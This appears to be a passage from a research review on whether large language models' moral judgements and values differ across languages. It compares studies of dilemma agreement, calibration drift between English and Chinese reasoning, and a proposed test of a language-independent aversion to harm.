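Every model's preferences varied between languages, but for most models misalignment had almost no correlation with the number of people who speak a language. On a scale from 0 to 2.45, Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment was 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in Icelandic and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

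Jin and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages are at no disadvantage. But they compared languages by number of speakers, which is a poor guide to resources, and their measure may favour models that guess. If people spared the default group 70 percent of the time on every dimension, a model choosing at random would be √6 × 0.2 = 0.49 away from people's answers, and only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6. GPT-4o mini was furthest from people's answers because it answered almost the same way every time. In Hungarian and Kazakh, Llama 3.1 70B spared the fitter person about half the time, which could mean that it was unbiased or that it was guessing.

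Studies that score models against a reference find weaker results in some languages with less text. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, 2024) gave GPT-4 and two other models a psychological test that measures how far a person relies on moral principles. Scores were substantially lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, with no clear order among those four. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, 2025) found that performance fell as the moral scenarios got longer, and fell most in languages they call low-resource. These include Vietnamese, which Deng and colleagues classed as high-resource.

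A later, broader study, *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tested 13 open models in six languages. Three of its four collections of dilemmas are translations. In the fourth, speakers of each language judged the dilemmas themselves, so a model gets no advantage from agreeing with Americans. Agreement with these native judgements (1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. By Common Crawl share, the first four are high-resource languages and the last two are medium-resource, so agreement roughly tracks resource level.

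This pattern weakens in newer commercial models. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging values differed by 26 points between its best and worst languages, while the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was under 12. The weak languages also varied by model. Qwen-3.5-Plus was weak in English but did best of all the models in Thai, and Claude Opus 4.5 did well in Urdu while its successor did poorly. If the amount of web text determined the results, successive models from one company would probably not differ so much in the same language.

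### Different answers and identical ones

If a model's judgement changes with language, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have picked up the norms of that language's speakers, it may understand the language poorly, or its values may be tied to the language it is using.

Farid and colleagues found that models do not agree with native judgements as well in Hindi as in English. If the models had picked up speakers' norms, agreement should be about the same in both languages. The study also tested whether native annotators' moral concerns predicted the models' choices. Concern for others' suffering, the closest match to an aversion to harm, did not predict them in any of the six languages.

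Low ability probably explains much of the Hindi result. If the two possible answers were equally common, a model that always gave the same one would score 0.33, almost exactly the Hindi figure. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) found that cultural answers are less consistent in lower-resource languages, which poor comprehension could also explain. The paper warns that its eight languages don't allow it to separate the effect of resource level from those of script, region or translation quality.

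Values tied to a language are easiest to see where the model knows both languages well. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested how nine models judged whether a person had behaved badly in everyday disputes. The language of the story and the language of the model's written reasoning were each set to English or Chinese. On 847 disputes from an internet forum, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. Most models were more lenient in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie note that bilingual people also tend to judge more leniently in a foreign language, so the shift might not be a fault of training.

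They then examined what had changed, using a regression for each model:

*log odds of a guilty verdict = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₇x₇*

where each *x* measures how prominent a moral consideration is in the story, such as harm, loyalty or fairness. The constant β₀ is the model's general severity, and the other coefficients show what it gives weight to. Severity changed with language, while the ranking of the considerations stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li, Kang and De Bie call this "calibration drift, not value drift". It resembles the made-up language A in the discussion of harm scores, where only the threshold needed correcting.

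The correlation is less reassuring than it looks because, with seven considerations, about three neighbouring pairs could swap places and still produce it. The paper's conclusion that the language of reasoning activates "genuinely different moral frameworks" also contradicts its discussion. The instruction to reason in Chinese included thinking as a native Chinese speaker, so some of the shift may be role-play. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

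Judgements that stay the same across languages are also hard to interpret, because the model may be applying English-language norms in translation. Farid and colleagues analysed one model's explanations and found that reasoning about overall consequences dominated in every language but Hindi, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. They associate this style with Western moral thinking and found little sign of the values that surveys report among speakers of the other languages.

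Farid and colleagues also searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for the wording of its moral explanations, and found only about 3 percent of the words in its English answers matched the retrieved passages. They infer that the model abstracts from its training text. The low overlap rules out large-scale copying, but a model could reword a learned English norm just as easily as a general value.

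### The pattern a general value would leave

Researchers need cases where a general value and exported English norms would lead to different answers. A model with a general aversion to harm should condemn serious injury as firmly in Swahili as in English, though its answers about family duty or etiquette could vary with the speakers' customs. In every language it understands, it should also resist dangerous false claims more than harmless ones, and object just as strongly to local harms that are missing from English safety data. A model with exported norms would follow American custom even when answering questions about etiquette in Swahili.

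None of these studies shows this pattern. Li, Kang and De Bie come closest, since stable priorities with varying severity might reflect a common set of values. But they tested two high-resource languages on everyday disputes, and the models could have learned their priorities mainly from English text. A common internal representation would not settle the question either. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) found that models answered the same dilemmas differently across six languages, yet an internal direction for a Chinese social value, computed in one language, could steer answers in others. As with refusal directions, a model can represent a value in a form that several languages share and still apply it unevenly across them.

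Shah and colleagues' method could provide part of the missing test. Researchers could pair each dangerous claim with an equally false but harmless one, and use ordinary questions to confirm that the model understands both. A model with a general aversion to harm should agree with the dangerous claims less often than the harmless ones in languages such as Hausa and Swahili, by about the same margin as in English.
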